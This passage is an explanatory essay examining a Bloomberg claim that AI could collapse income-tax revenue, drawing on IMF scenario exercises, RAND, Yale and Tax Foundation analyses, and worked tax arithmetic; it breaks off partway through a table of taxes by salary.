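# Bloomberg's warning that AI could collapse income-tax revenue, and the evidence on it

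## What the Bloomberg article argued, and how governments tax work

Governments in rich countries raise about half of their tax revenue from people's incomes and wages. If artificial intelligence (AI) took over a large part of paid work, they would lose some of this revenue. In a Bloomberg feature published on 16 July 2026, David Ramli argued that the most likely AI doomsday is a fall in income-tax receipts, well ahead of killer robots or conscious machines.

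### The article and its reception

Accounts of the feature come from the Russian press, which translated and summarised it on 19 July, so they do not give Ramli's original English wording. The fullest is *Bloomberg описал сценарий "конца света" из-за ИИ, о котором никто не говорит* (2026), in the Russian government's newspaper, Российская газета. By that account, the story starts in December 2025, when 50 specialists in finance and technology met at the Washington headquarters of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to model how AI might upset the world economy. Their findings were mixed, but Ramli concluded from the meeting that such specialists increasingly see the tax problem as the urgent one.

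Bloomberg argues that AI has barely begun to show its uses and already threatens whole categories of office work around the world. Budgets depend heavily on those jobs, so revenue would drop just when governments had to spend more on unemployment benefits, retraining and public order. Combined with years of uncertainty, this could cause decades of instability and possibly bring governments down. *СМИ назвали сценарий "конца света" из-за ИИ* (2026), the version from the state news agency РИА Новости, adds that even a fairly small rise in unemployment could hit public finances hard if the lost jobs are well paid, and much of the argument depends on this point.

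Ramli seems to offer few solutions. According to Life.ru's *«Конец света, о котором никто не говорит»* (2026), the feature includes a general consumption tax as one option, but most proposals face resistance because people don't want to pay more. The same account says economists, including former Swedish finance minister Anders Borg, compare the present with the decades of early industrial Britain when output grew and real wages did not. Карпенко (2026), in *Назван неожиданный сценарий конца света из-за искусственного интеллекта*, reports Ramli's view that the world's richest and most powerful people see the shortfall coming and have no answer to it.

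Summaries in several outlets give the passage on decades of instability in nearly identical words, which suggests that the translation is faithful there. The summaries are less reliable on the article's qualifications. Only Российская газета mentions that the IMF meeting reached mixed conclusions, and a reader of the other versions would think the experts had agreed on a catastrophic outcome.

People were already discussing this scenario, including on Bloomberg, although the Russian versions also give the feature a title to the effect that nobody is. In February the investor Alap Shah, whose co-written report on AI and jobs had helped set off a fall in share prices, told Bloomberg TV that governments should consider taxing windfall gains from AI, according to Bloomberg's *Citrini Report Author Maps Out Playbook for Dealing With AI* (2026). By June the idea had enough well-known backers to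 draw a rebuttal from Bunn and Muresiano (2026) of the Tax Foundation, an American think tank. Their *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong* argued that the tax code needs no "apocalypse clause". In the same month as Ramli's feature, *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, by the academic economists Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), analysed long-term scenarios that combine faster growth, more inequality, lost jobs and a larger share of income for the owners of capital.

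The ending, which suggests that governments might fall, seems to be Ramli's own contribution. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner write about federal debt and possible policy responses. Ramli's claim goes further and needs a different kind of evidence.

### Four kinds of tax

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries, defines a tax as a compulsory payment for which the payer gets no proportionate benefit. Its *Revenue Statistics 2025* counts compulsory social security contributions as taxes, although people often think of them as insurance. Four kinds of tax bring in more than nine-tenths of tax revenue.

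Personal income tax is a tax on what individuals receive, mostly wages but also interest, dividends, capital gains and some business profits. Rates usually rise with income, which is important to Ramli's argument. Suppose the rate is 10 percent on the first $50,000 and 30 percent on everything above. Somebody who earns $50,000 pays $5,000, and somebody who earns $200,000 pays $50,000. The treasury therefore loses ten times as much revenue if the second job disappears, although its salary is only four times as large. *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026), a study for the research institute RAND, makes the same point about the United States, where highly paid white-collar jobs account for so much income that losing them would have an outsize effect on federal revenue. If AI instead mainly takes clerical and junior office jobs, which pay less, income-tax revenue will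 fall less than the number of lost jobs suggests.

Payroll tax falls on wages alone. Employers, employees or both pay it, usually towards pensions, health care or unemployment benefits, and most countries call it social contributions. The rate tends to be flat, and some countries stop charging above a ceiling, as the United States does for its Social Security pensions. A government therefore loses less payroll tax than income tax when a high salary disappears. But it cannot charge payroll tax on a shareholder's dividends, as it can income tax. According to the OECD's *Financing of Social Protection* (2026), labour income is the main source of money for social protection in most member countries, and shrinking working-age populations put that source under pressure regardless of AI.

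Companies pay corporate tax on their profits, which are revenue minus costs, including wages. Suppose a firm replaces an employee who earns $100,000 a year with software that costs $20,000 a year. If nothing else changes, the firm's taxable profit rises by $80,000, and the software company pays tax on any profit it makes from the other $20,000. The lost salary has moved into the corporate tax base, where the rate may be lower and the profit may be reported in another country. Competition can also push the firm to cut its prices, in which case customers gain and part of the old salary is no longer in anyone's taxable income.

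Consumption taxes fall on spending. The main one is value-added tax (VAT). Each business in a supply chain charges VAT on its sales and deducts the VAT it paid on its purchases, so the final buyer bears the full tax. A government collects VAT whether the buyer's money came from a salary, a dividend or a pension, which is why a consumption tax looks like a natural replacement for taxes on wages. But as Price and Suresh point out, most households spend out of their wages, so mass job losses would also shrink the consumption-tax base, though less directly.

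The table below compares three tax systems. The first two columns use 2023 data from the OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025) and cover all levels of government. The third breaks down receipts from the US Treasury's *Monthly Treasury Statement* (2026) for the first ten months of the 2026 fiscal year (October 2025 to July 2026).

| Share of tax revenue, percent | OECD average | United States, all levels | US federal government |
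|---|---|---|---|
| Personal income tax | 23.7 | 40.0 | 52.8 |
| Payroll tax (social contributions) | 25.5 | 23.5 | 34.0 |
| Corporate tax | 11.9 | 8.6 | 6.5 |
| Consumption taxes, including customs duties | 31.3 | 16.6 | 5.3 |
| Property, estate and gift taxes | 5.1 | 11.3 | 0.8 |
| Other | 2.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Personal income and payroll taxes make up 49 percent of government revenue in the average OECD country, 64 percent across all levels of government in the United States, and 87 percent for the US federal government alone. The federal share is so high because the United States has no VAT, and sales and property taxes go to states and localities. Much of the writing on AI and tax is about the federal budget, so its numbers will overstate the problem for countries that rely heavily on VAT.

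In those ten months, the federal government collected $2,369 billion in personal income tax, $1,523 billion in payroll tax and $293 billion in corporate tax. A 10 percent fall in personal income and payroll tax would have cost it about $389 billion, and corporate tax receipts would have had to more than double to make up the loss.

### How much of this is really tax on work

Taxes on labour provide two-thirds, three-quarters or 84 percent of US federal revenue, depending on what one counts. Price and Suresh get the last figure, for 2024, by adding all personal income tax to all payroll tax. This common shortcut overstates labour's share, because some personal income tax falls on capital income, the income people get from owning things (profits, dividends, interest, rent and capital gains).

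Until recently there was little comparable data on how much income tax comes from wages. In a separate chapter, the OECD (2025) published figures for 29 countries, dividing personal income tax revenue among wages, self-employment, capital, and pensions and benefits. The countries made the estimates themselves, most of them from tax returns or withholding records. Wages were the largest source in every country and supplied between 60 and 80 percent of the total in 15 of them. On average, income tax on capital raised 0.5 percent of a country's annual output (GDP), compared with 6.0 percent for wages. Part of that gap is due to how revenue is classified. Countries that tax dividends or capital gains outside the income tax record that revenue elsewhere, and stock options count as wages.

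Those proportions make it easy to see where the competing American figures come from. Let *w* be the fraction of personal income tax that falls on wages. Labour's share of federal revenue, in percent, is then

$$34 + 53w$$

with the payroll and income tax shares from the table. If *w* is 0.6, the answer is 66 percent. If *w* is 0.8, it is 76 percent, and if every dollar of income tax came from wages it would be 87 percent, which is the RAND method applied to 2026. The 60-to-80 range is the commonest one across the OECD's countries and is no measurement of the United States, so this only shows that two-thirds and three-quarters are both reasonable answers.

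A cruder check uses the taxes that employers withhold from pay. The Congressional Budget Office, which produces fiscal estimates for Congress, put these at $2,228 billion for October to April in its *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026), or 67 percent of total receipts of $3,320 billion. The withholding figure is too high because it doesn't subtract refunds to wage earners, and too low because it omits the self-employed, who pay their own tax. Two-thirds is still probably about right.

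The lower figures are the better guide for Ramli's argument. If AI replaces staff and makes companies more profitable, revenue from taxes on dividends and capital gains should rise. The 84 percent figure includes that revenue in the amount at risk, though it is one of the few things that might help offset the losses.

The argument depends on the labour share, the part of national income paid to workers. The rest is the capital share. The Harvard economist Kenneth Rogoff thinks AI is likely to raise the capital share. Because governments find capital harder to tax, he expects that revenue will probably grow more slowly than output unless they make a determined effort to tax capital more. This is a weaker claim than Ramli's, though the two are easily confused. Ramli's argument requires revenue to fall, but revenue can grow more slowly than output and still rise every year. Suppose output is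 100 and the labour share is 60 percent, so workers receive 60. If output grows by a fifth, to 120, and the labour share drops to 54 percent, which would be a very large shift, workers receive about 65, and a government that taxes wages collects more than before. Total wages would shrink only if the labour share fell below 50 percent.

### The argument in five steps

Taken apart, the Bloomberg argument makes five claims. The division is a reconstruction, since in the press accounts Ramli runs them together:

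1. AI removes well-paid office jobs faster than the people who held them find comparable ones.
2. Total wage income falls, and with it the labour tax base, meaning all the wages on which a government can charge income tax and payroll tax.
3. Other taxes do not make up the loss.
4. Public spending rises at the same time.
5. Governments fail to adapt, and long instability follows.

Layoff announcements are poor evidence for step 1, because the claim is about speed. Economists call the loss of a job to a machine displacement, and it happens all the time without harming the budget, as long as people move on to similar work. Ramli's claim would be supported if former office workers stayed unemployed for long periods or came back at much lower pay, or if employers stopped hiring graduates, which layoff counts don't measure. Steady office employment at firms that use AI heavily would count against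 the claim. Steady employment at firms that hardly use AI is weak evidence, because diffusion, the spread of a technology through the economy, can lag years behind what the technology can do, in which case the step hasn't been tested yet.

Step 2 can fail even where step 1 holds. The remaining office workers may become more productive and win raises, and demand may raise wages in nursing or construction. So the first thing to watch is total wages, and the second is how they are distributed. Because tax rates rise with income, the tax collected on wages can drop even if total wages stay flat, if pay shifts from lawyers to care workers. Conversely, a few extremely well-paid specialists could hold income-tax revenue up while employment falls.

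Economists disagree most visibly about step 3. Price and Suresh find that higher corporate profits would not fully replace the lost taxes on labour unless governments raised corporate tax rates a lot. Yale's Budget Lab published Iselin and Nunn's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026) four days after Ramli's feature. It projects that rapid AI growth could add up to $216 billion to federal revenue by 2030, though a shift towards capital income may trim the gain. These results conflict less than they appear to, because the RAND study starts from machines replacing workers and the Yale study from faster growth. Much of the disagreement is therefore about steps 1 and 2. Tax data would support step 3 if receipts shrank while profits boomed, and would refute it if revenue from corporate and capital gains taxes rose enough to match the loss on wages.

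Step 4 is less automatic than it looks. People without jobs claim benefits, but unemployment benefits run out in many countries, and retraining programmes exist only if a legislature funds them, so a government can keep spending down by letting the displaced get poorer. Ageing also pushes up spending on pensions and health care, so anyone looking for the effect of AI has to separate the two. AI might make some public services cheaper to run, which would count against the claim. The United States clearly has little room for a fiscal shock. In the ten months to July 2026, the federal government spent $6,284 billion and ran a deficit of $1,799 billion. It paid more in net interest ($931 billion) than it spent on defence ($804 billion).

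The last step is about politics, so budget data can't prove or disprove it. Evidence for it would include failed tax reforms, lenders losing trust in governments, and unrest after benefit cuts. The best evidence against it is that governments have changed their tax systems before. In the OECD figures, average tax revenue rose from 24.9 percent of GDP in 1965 to 33.7 percent in 2023. VAT, which hardly existed in 1965, brought in 5.1 percent of GDP by 1990 and 6.8 percent by 2023.

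The details of that history are less reassuring. VAT largely replaced older taxes on goods, and consumption taxes as a whole grew by only one percentage point of GDP in those 58 years. Nearly two-thirds of the increase in revenue came from personal income tax and social contributions, though the comparison is rough because the countries in the average changed over the period. When governments needed more money, they mostly raised taxes on work, an option they would lose if step 2 came true.

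## Scenario exercises at the IMF and elsewhere

The IMF and the Economics of Transformative AI Initiative, a research group at the University of Virginia, ran the December 2025 meeting that opens Ramli's story. Eleven authors later published the results as an IMF Note, a short staff paper. The IMF's *Artificial Intelligence* page dates the Note to 3 April 2026, more than three months before the Bloomberg feature.

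The conclusions about tax come from a scenario exercise, in which participants are given a possible future to assume and work out what would follow. They are not asked how likely it is. Anton Korinek, the Virginia economist who co-organised the workshop, had recommended the method two years earlier in the IMF's magazine, F&D (2023), because he thought the future of AI was too uncertain for policymakers to plan around a single path.

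### The workshop of December 2025

The first day consisted of talks and economics papers. The second was a closed half-day session under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants share what they heard but not who said it. According to the programme on the IMF's *Workshop on Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) page, the purpose was to prepare for "out-of-distribution events", which are unlike anything in the data that forecasters normally use.

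*Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) puts attendance at around 50, as do press accounts of Ramli's feature. Its appendix lists about 30 IMF staff and 15 outsiders, so most of the finance and technology specialists in Ramli's feature worked for the IMF. The outsiders came from institutions such as Google DeepMind, RAND, the Federal Reserve and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The appendix lists no finance ministry or tax authority.

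The participants split into six groups of seven or eight, each with two moderators. Together the groups covered productivity and growth, jobs and income distribution, inequality between countries and migration, trade and capital flows, financial stability, and "policy space", meaning how much room governments and central banks have to act. Policy space included tax, public spending and monetary policy.

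Every group started from the assumption that AI would match human experts within five years and would be technically able to do most mental and physical work by the early 2030s, using robots for the physical work. The organisers took this timetable from the heads of leading AI companies, and Barhoumi and colleagues acknowledge that it is much faster than the median economic forecast implies. The 2025 exercise had no equivalent of the business-as-usual scenario in Korinek's 2023 article, in which AI automates some tasks and opens up new opportunities for the workers affected. AI has advanced quickly enough since then that the omission matters less than it might have, but no group looked at what happens to public budgets if AI turns out to be only moderately capable.

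The two scenarios differ in how quickly AI spreads. In the slow one, many countries pass restrictive AI rules and protect existing jobs. Licensing requirements and the cost of human supervision slow the adoption of AI in services, and safety standards slow the adoption of robots in factories and mines. In 2027 investors lose patience with the low returns, and the companies that borrowed to build data centres get into financial trouble. The organisers called this scenario "baseline diffusion", although economists usually use "baseline" for the path they expect.

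In the "runaway diffusion" scenario, companies adopt AI everywhere under minimal regulation. AI does the thinking work in finance, health care and education with little supervision, robots build more robots, and some firms operate with few or no employees. Employers in much of the economy still pay people but increasingly see them as optional.

The groups went through their scenario twice. In the first round, "Status Quo", they assumed that governments changed nothing. In the second, "Governments Respond", they assumed whatever policy changes they considered likely or important. A group might consider a new tax important but expect no parliament to pass it. The write-up doesn't separate likely changes from important ones, so we can't use the second round to judge whether governments would adapt, which is step 5 of the Bloomberg argument.

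Step 1 has a similar problem. The description of runaway diffusion already includes large-scale job loss, so the participants started from the premise that AI would displace office workers rather than reaching it as a conclusion.

### What the groups concluded about revenue

The exercise is most useful for steps 2, 3 and 4. On step 2, Barhoumi and colleagues report that falling employment and wages would weaken the personal income tax base even if the remaining workers earn more, especially under runaway diffusion. They give no calculation. If a fifth of the wage bill disappeared, the people still in work would need raises averaging 25 percent to restore the total. That seems a lot to expect in a labour market full of displaced professionals, but whether it is too much depends on how fast productivity grows, which the Note does not estimate either.

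On step 3, they think higher corporate taxes may offset only part of the loss, because capital can move, a few companies may dominate the market, and countries compete on tax. The earlier example of a firm that replaces a $100,000 employee with $20,000 of software shows how the first two reasons work together. The firm keeps $80,000 as extra profit, which its own government can tax. But if the software company faces little competition and raises its price to $70,000, the firm's extra profit falls to $30,000 and the software company gets the $70,000. If that company is abroad, or books its profit abroad, the government that used to tax the salary may be unable to tax that money.

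This is why the Note describes the pressure as sharpest for countries that mainly buy AI services instead of producing them. That point is probably the most useful thing the workshop adds to the argument, and none of the accounts of Ramli's feature mentions it. The United States is home to the main AI companies, so the same tax system largely covers both the lost salaries and the new profits. A country that imports its AI can lose tax revenue from salaries without gaining any from those profits.

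The groups also expected spending to rise, as step 4 requires. In many countries, people qualify for social insurance through contributions from their wages. As jobs become scarcer, these schemes lose contributors while claims increase, and a graduate who never finds a first job may not qualify for benefits. Participants wanted benefits that depend less on formal employment. In the more extreme scenarios, they expected pressure for a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone.

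In the slow scenario, pressure on budgets builds gradually, and Barhoumi and colleagues judge slow, uneven adoption to be broadly compatible with countries' existing fiscal systems. The mixed findings in Российская газета's account of the meeting probably refer to this. Both scenarios assume the same technology, and the size of the tax problem depends almost entirely on how quickly employers adopt it.

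Some of the first day's material also gives reason to doubt a sudden collapse. Ioana Marinescu of the University of Pennsylvania presented work with Konrad Körding that divides the economy into tasks people can do remotely and tasks that require someone to be physically present. In their model, AI replaces people in remote tasks, and they move to physical ones. Wages may rise at first and then fall as more workers share a fixed amount of equipment in physical jobs. According to the Note's interpretation of the model, neither a sharp fall in wages nor explosive growth is likely without a major structural change.

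Another first-day discussion covered a threat to budgets that doesn't depend on job losses. If investors come to expect very fast growth from AI, real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) could rise years before the growth arrives. Governments with large debts would then pay more to borrow while their revenue stayed the same. Barhoumi and colleagues add that current rates offer little evidence that investors expect this.

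### Where Bloomberg's version goes further

The press accounts describe the mechanism correctly. The Note covers weaker income-tax bases, rising social spending and the worry that profits won't fill the gap. Ramli also reportedly concluded that specialists of this kind increasingly see the tax problem as the urgent one, but the Note doesn't rank tax above the other dangers. It gives comparable space to financial instability, the concentration of economic power in a few AI companies and the gap between rich and poor countries, and it treats managing the transition as the main task. Ramli may have heard something stronger from individual participants. The Chatham House Rule would have allowed them to pass on what the groups discussed, but the published text doesn't show whether they did.

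The Note doesn't estimate how much revenue any country would lose or give a probability for either scenario. It covers five years, so it can't support a prediction of decades of instability. On politics, Barhoumi and colleagues discuss public trust, resistance to AI and the risk that badly designed help for displaced workers will go unclaimed, but they don't predict that governments will fall.

It is also not an IMF forecast. A disclaimer at the front attributes the views to the authors, not to the IMF, its Executive Board or its management. It would therefore be wrong to describe the workshop as the IMF warning of a tax collapse, though the IMF's managing director has since come closer to saying something like that.

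### Georgieva on jobs and taxes

At Davos in January 2026, IMF head Kristalina Georgieva compared AI to a tsunami hitting the labour market and worried about young people whose first jobs consist of the tasks that AI takes over, according to Fortune (2026). In August she said AI's future effects were subject to "significant unknowns", according to Xinhua's *Risk of falling behind on AI most profound in developing economies* (2026). In a speech in Singapore on 7 October, she named AI, heavy borrowing and war as three simultaneous pressures on the world economy. Her main fiscal message was that countries had put off dealing with their debts for too long, Kurtenbach (2026) reported in *IMF chief urges countries to do more to curb debt*.

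She connected AI and tax more directly five days later, at the IMF and World Bank annual meetings in Bangkok. She called AI "a slow-moving tsunami", and The Irish Times' *‘A slow-moving tsunami’* (2026) put the threat to jobs and taxes in its headline. Two reports describe the tax danger differently. In *IMF chief warns AI’s ‘slow-moving tsunami’ is coming* (Fore, 2026), the danger is that disruption in the labour market will make people spend less, which reduces tax revenue. RT (2026), the Russian state broadcaster, relays a Bloomberg report in which the danger is that the economy will shift from labour, the traditional main source of tax, to capital.

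She may well have made both points, but they describe separate mechanisms. The first requires households to become poorer, or at least more cautious, and it reduces revenue from VAT and sales taxes. The second could happen even if everyone had a job and consumer spending stayed strong, as long as profits grew faster than wages.

She was more careful about jobs than the tsunami image suggests. "Burst the myth that AI is shrinking demand for people," she told the Bangkok audience, according to Fore's report. She thinks AI is shifting that demand for now, but allowed that this might change. On 16 October she called the net effect on jobs positive. But she said many of the new jobs are low-paid service jobs, created by the spending of people who gain from the investment boom. *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reports her example of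 a young person who would once have gone into routine professional work and now serves coffee at Starbucks.

That example also matters for tax. Under the simple schedule from the previous section, with 10 percent tax on the first $50,000 and 30 percent above it, a graduate earning $80,000 pays $14,000. The same graduate earning $30,000 in a café pays $3,000. Employment hasn't changed, but the government has lost almost four-fifths of the tax. If Georgieva is right about where the new jobs are, the labour tax base could shrink while the unemployment rate stayed low, and people watching only for mass unemployment would miss the decline.

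Georgieva (2026) sets out her position most carefully in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong*, a post on the IMF's blog dated 15 October. She says AI may raise growth but could also "reduce labor income, increase inequality, and erode the tax base", so she wants governments to re-examine their medium-term budget plans. She also writes that AI has had no apparent effect on the job market so far, although IMF research on Asia and the Pacific found that employers' demand had fallen by about 10 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI.

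Her post gives a number that the December workshop lacked. She thinks AI could add about half a percentage point a year to global growth over the next decade, which would leave output roughly 5 percent higher than without it. If the labour share fell from 60 to 57 percent over the same period, workers as a group would earn about the same as without AI, and the whole gain would go to the owners of capital. Total wages could still rise for other reasons, so this falls well short of the collapse in step 2. But even without runaway diffusion, a treasury that depends on taxing wages could gain almost no revenue from AI.

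Since January, the IMF has moved its public position closer to Ramli's, mostly by adding a concern about tax revenue to its existing concern about jobs. Georgieva still describes erosion of the tax base as a possibility. She has not estimated the loss, and in these statements she presents it as a reason to plan.

### The Citrini scenario

Citrini Research, an American investment-research firm, had published a far bleaker scenario in February. This report, which Alap Shah co-wrote, is written as a memo from June 2028 looking back at how things went wrong. Lichtenberg (2026) summarizes it in detail in *‘Ghost GDP,’ a white-collar recession, and the death of friction*. In the scenario, companies adopt AI and make record profits while laying off office workers, who then cut their spending. Sales weaken, so companies protect their margins by buying more AI and laying off more people, in a loop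 with "no natural brake". By 2028, US unemployment is 10.2 percent and the S&P 500 index of large American companies has fallen 38 percent from its peak.

Citrini called the output from this process "ghost GDP" because it appears in the national accounts but never becomes consumer spending. The memo also described the US government's revenue base as, in effect, a tax on human time. That is roughly right, since taxes on labour supply about two-thirds of federal revenue, or slightly more.

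Office workers matter so much in this scenario because, by Citrini's figures, they account for roughly three-quarters of discretionary spending in the US and about half of employment. When they lose their jobs, they take gig work, which pushes down pay for the people already doing it. Their mortgages then become a problem, because banks lent on the assumption that they would stay in well-paid professional jobs.

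In the IMF exercise, income moves from workers to owners, and the question is whether governments can tax it there. In Citrini's 2028 scenario, owners lose too because the stock market crashes, so a government would collect less tax on both wages and capital gains in the same years. That makes the revenue problem worse, but it also makes the scenario look more like an ordinary deep recession. US unemployment also reached 10 percent in 2009, then came down again. This time, Citrini claims, the lost incomes would never recover, because AI would keep improving at whatever work displaced workers tried next. If that claim is wrong, the scenario amounts to little more than a few years of weak tax revenue.

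One objection to Citrini's scenario is that the lost wages don't vanish, because AI makes goods and services cheaper and households can spend what they save on things that don't exist yet. Lichtenberg cites the investor Tom Lee's comparison with farming, which once employed 30 to 40 percent of workers and now employs 2 to 5 percent, while the economy found other uses for the people and the money. The "ghost" metaphor has a related weakness, because although machines buy nothing, everything they produce is income for somebody, and shareholders spend and invest. Citrini would have to show that shareholders would spend too little of that income to keep the economy going.

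These are good answers to a story about collapsing demand, but weaker answers to one about tax. Falling prices can make a household on a lower salary as well off as before, but its income tax depends on the salary in dollars, so the government still collects less. Some of the government's costs would fall with prices, but its existing debts mostly would not. The change in farming took generations, while the one in Citrini's scenario takes about two years. Step 1 depends on displaced people failing to find comparable work in time, so the farming comparison, as an example of slow adjustment, does little to refute it.

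Other critics question whether AI can replace so many people. Tanmai Gopal, who runs the software company PromptQL, told Fortune that about 70 percent of tasks can't be automated, because the context workers rely on changes too quickly to keep training AI on it. That is one executive's estimate from February, and the limit could change quickly. Customers may also want a human financial adviser or personal trainer even where software could do the job. This limit seems more likely to last because it doesn't depend on the state of the technology, though it applies more to personal trainers than to people who process insurance claims.

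Citrini gives precise figures where the IMF Note gives none, but the precision can mislead. The 10.2 percent is part of a scenario presented as a thought exercise, not an estimate.

### What a scenario can establish

A later exercise came closer to step 5. In June 2026 the Windfall Trust, an organisation that works on the economic effects of AI, hosted more than 40 people from economics, technology and public policy at the Peterson Institute for International Economics in Washington. The scenario was set in 2030, with growth nearly doubled and underemployment up from 8 to 14 percent, including among college graduates. According to the trust's *Brief #13*, policymakers at the meeting predicted more unrest and fewer births, and thought retraining wouldn't be enough. The brief also mentions open discussion of taxing AI companies.

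In this exercise too, the numbers were assumptions. The organisers set underemployment at 14 percent, and the participants predicted unrest. Their prediction deserves some weight as an informed opinion about how people would react to a weak job market in a booming economy, but it isn't evidence about whether underemployment will reach 14 percent.

These meetings also overlap too much to count as independent evidence. The Windfall Trust also helped design the IMF's scenarios, and in late July it ran another workshop with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation that had taken part in the IMF exercise. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* describes 46 participants from AI companies, unions, civil society and international organisations, who again worked through two contrasting futures. The keynote speaker at the IMF workshop was the president of RAND, which published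 Price and Suresh's study of federal revenue in 2026. This overlap isn't improper, because the field is small. But if the same people write the starting assumptions, the meetings will probably reach similar conclusions, so agreement among the three is much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent studies.

Scenario exercises also have no standard procedure that would let outsiders check the work. CFG, a European think tank, cites a literature review that found foresight in technology governance still lacks standardised frameworks and tends to be done in whatever way is practical for the decision at hand. Another team could run the same scenario with different people and reach different conclusions, with no way to show which team was right.

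In an earlier post, Partnership on AI describes scenarios as a way to test assumptions and identify important choices, rather than debate probabilities in the abstract. The IMF exercise did fairly well by that standard. It identified a plausible route from job losses to weaker public finances, and places where governments are unprepared, such as benefits that people can only earn through a job. Participants also complained that nobody has good, timely data on how widely firms use AI, so governments can't tell the slow scenario from the fast one while there is still time to act. These points hold even if runaway diffusion is unlikely, and a finance ministry could reasonably prepare for a one-in-twenty chance of it.

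Ramli makes a different kind of claim. He calls the fall in income-tax receipts the *most likely* AI doomsday, which he needs probabilities to support. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, for example, collects probabilistic predictions from 69 leading economists, 52 specialists in AI industry and policy, and 38 people with a record of accurate forecasting. Events can prove such predictions wrong. The IMF groups' conclusion that income-tax bases weaken "particularly under rapid diffusion" is hard to disprove because it gives no date or amount.

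## The arithmetic of moving income from wages to profits

A short formula can put rough amounts on what the IMF groups described only in words. It splits national income into the part that goes to workers and the part that goes to owners, and applies one tax rate to each:

$$\text{revenue} = \text{national income} \times (\text{labour tax rate} \times \text{labour share} + \text{capital tax rate} \times \text{capital share})$$

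These are effective tax rates, meaning the tax people actually pay divided by the income they pay it on, after deductions, deferral and avoidance.

In this example, national income is 100, and the government taxes labour income at 26 percent and capital income at 15 percent. Both rates are illustrative. Dynan and colleagues use them as rough federal figures for the richest fifth of American households, and the 26 percent is an average over all the main federal taxes those households pay, including some on capital. If the labour share is 60 percent, the government collects 21.6, with 15.6 from workers and 6.0 from owners. If the labour share falls to 50 percent, wages fall by a sixth and revenue falls by about a twentieth, to 20.5, with 13.0 from workers and 7.5 from owners.

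National income would have to grow by 5.4 percent to bring revenue back to 21.6. If every dollar of income went to capital, revenue would fall to 15.0, and income would have to grow by 44 percent to make up the loss.

### The break-even condition

Write *a* for the labour tax rate, *b* for the capital tax rate, *s* for the labour share and *Y* for national income, with 0 marking the values before the change and 1 the values after it. Revenue per dollar of income is *b* + (*a* − *b*)*s*, so total revenue stays the same when

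$$\frac{Y_1}{Y_0} = \frac{b + (a-b)\,s_0}{b + (a-b)\,s_1}$$

If income grows by more than this, revenue rises despite the lower labour share.

Each dollar of lost wages costs the government *a* in tax, and each dollar of new profit brings in *b*, so owners must gain *a*/*b* dollars for every dollar that workers lose to keep revenue from falling. With *a* at 26 percent and *b* at 15 percent, that is $1.73. A company that replaces staff with software and produces no more than before can turn a dollar of wages into at most a dollar of profit, so the swap by itself always loses revenue. The other 73 cents of profit has to come from extra output.

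It also follows that revenue can't fall while total wages hold steady, because the government would still collect 15 cents of each new dollar even if owners took all the growth. Revenue can hold steady even if wages fall. In the example with 5.4 percent growth, total wages drop 12 percent, from 60 to 52.7, but revenue doesn't change, so step 2 of the Bloomberg argument would be true and step 3 false.

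The growth needed to restore revenue depends heavily on the gap between the two tax rates. The table shows the required percentage growth in national income, with the labour rate held at 26 percent and a starting labour share of 60 percent.

| Capital tax rate | Labour share falls to 50% | Falls to 30% | Falls to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.9 | 32 | 96 |
| 15% | 5.4 | 18 | 44 |
| 20% | 2.6 | 8.3 | 18 |
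| 26% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row roughly matches the view of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Its paper *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth* puts the top federal rate on both labour and capital at about 40 percent, and the average rate on both at close to half that. If so, the labour share drops out of the formula and revenue depends only on the size of the economy. Price and Suresh, however, find that corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match the rates on labour. The findings differ partly because Cato adds the tax shareholders pay on dividends and capital gains to the tax the company has already paid.

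Adding the two is right in principle, but owners can put off capital gains tax until they sell, and a company's taxable profit can be much smaller than its earnings. Muresianu points out in the Tax Foundation's *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel* that US companies can now deduct spending on short-lived assets as readily as wages. An AI company that puts its earnings into new equipment every year may therefore owe little corporate tax while the boom lasts. There is probably a gap between the rates, but the 11 percentage points are not a measurement of it.

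The speed of the shift matters as much as its size, because economic growth raises revenue in the meantime. If the economy grows by 2 percent a year after inflation, then at the illustrative rates the labour share would have to fall from 60 to 56 percent within one year, or to about 41 percent within five, for revenue to drop. Either would be a very large shift. But the formula takes national income as given, and income falls in a recession. In a slump like the one Citrini imagined, revenue would drop even if the labour share didn't change.

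*If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Wenger, 2026), a later RAND brief, says AI could displace 10 to 15 percent of the hours Americans work over the next 15 years. (It puts labour taxes at two-thirds of federal revenue, while RAND's August study put them at 84 percent.) The calculation here uses the upper figure and assumes that nobody finds other work and that all the lost pay becomes profit. If the displaced hours earned average pay, 15 percent of wages, or 9 points of national income, would move to profits, and extra growth of 0.3 percent a year would make up the lost revenue. If those hours paid twice the average, it would take about 0.6 percent a year.

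That is well within ordinary growth. However, Wenger expects AI to hit lawyers, analysts, software developers and financial professionals hardest, and a single labour tax rate understates the revenue the government loses when these workers lose their jobs.

### Which jobs disappear

The table below uses US federal rates for 2026 and a single worker with no children and no other income. This worker pays no income tax on the first $16,100 and 10 percent on the next $12,400 (IRS, 2025). The rate on further income rises to 12, 22 and then 24 percent, the highest bracket reached in the table. Employer and employee also each pay 6.2 percent for Social Security on wages up to $184,500 (Social Security Administration, *Automatic Determinations*) and 1.45 percent for Medicare on all wages (Bloomberg Tax, *Social Security Wage Base Rising to $184,500 for 2026*, 2025). The last column applies the 21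 percent corporate tax rate to the whole cost of the job, including the employer's half of payroll tax.

| Salary | Income tax | Payroll tax, both halves | Total | Corporate tax if the job's whole cost became profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $2,620 | $6,120 | $8,740 | $9,043 |
| $60,000 | $5,020 | $9,180 | $14,200 | $13,564 |
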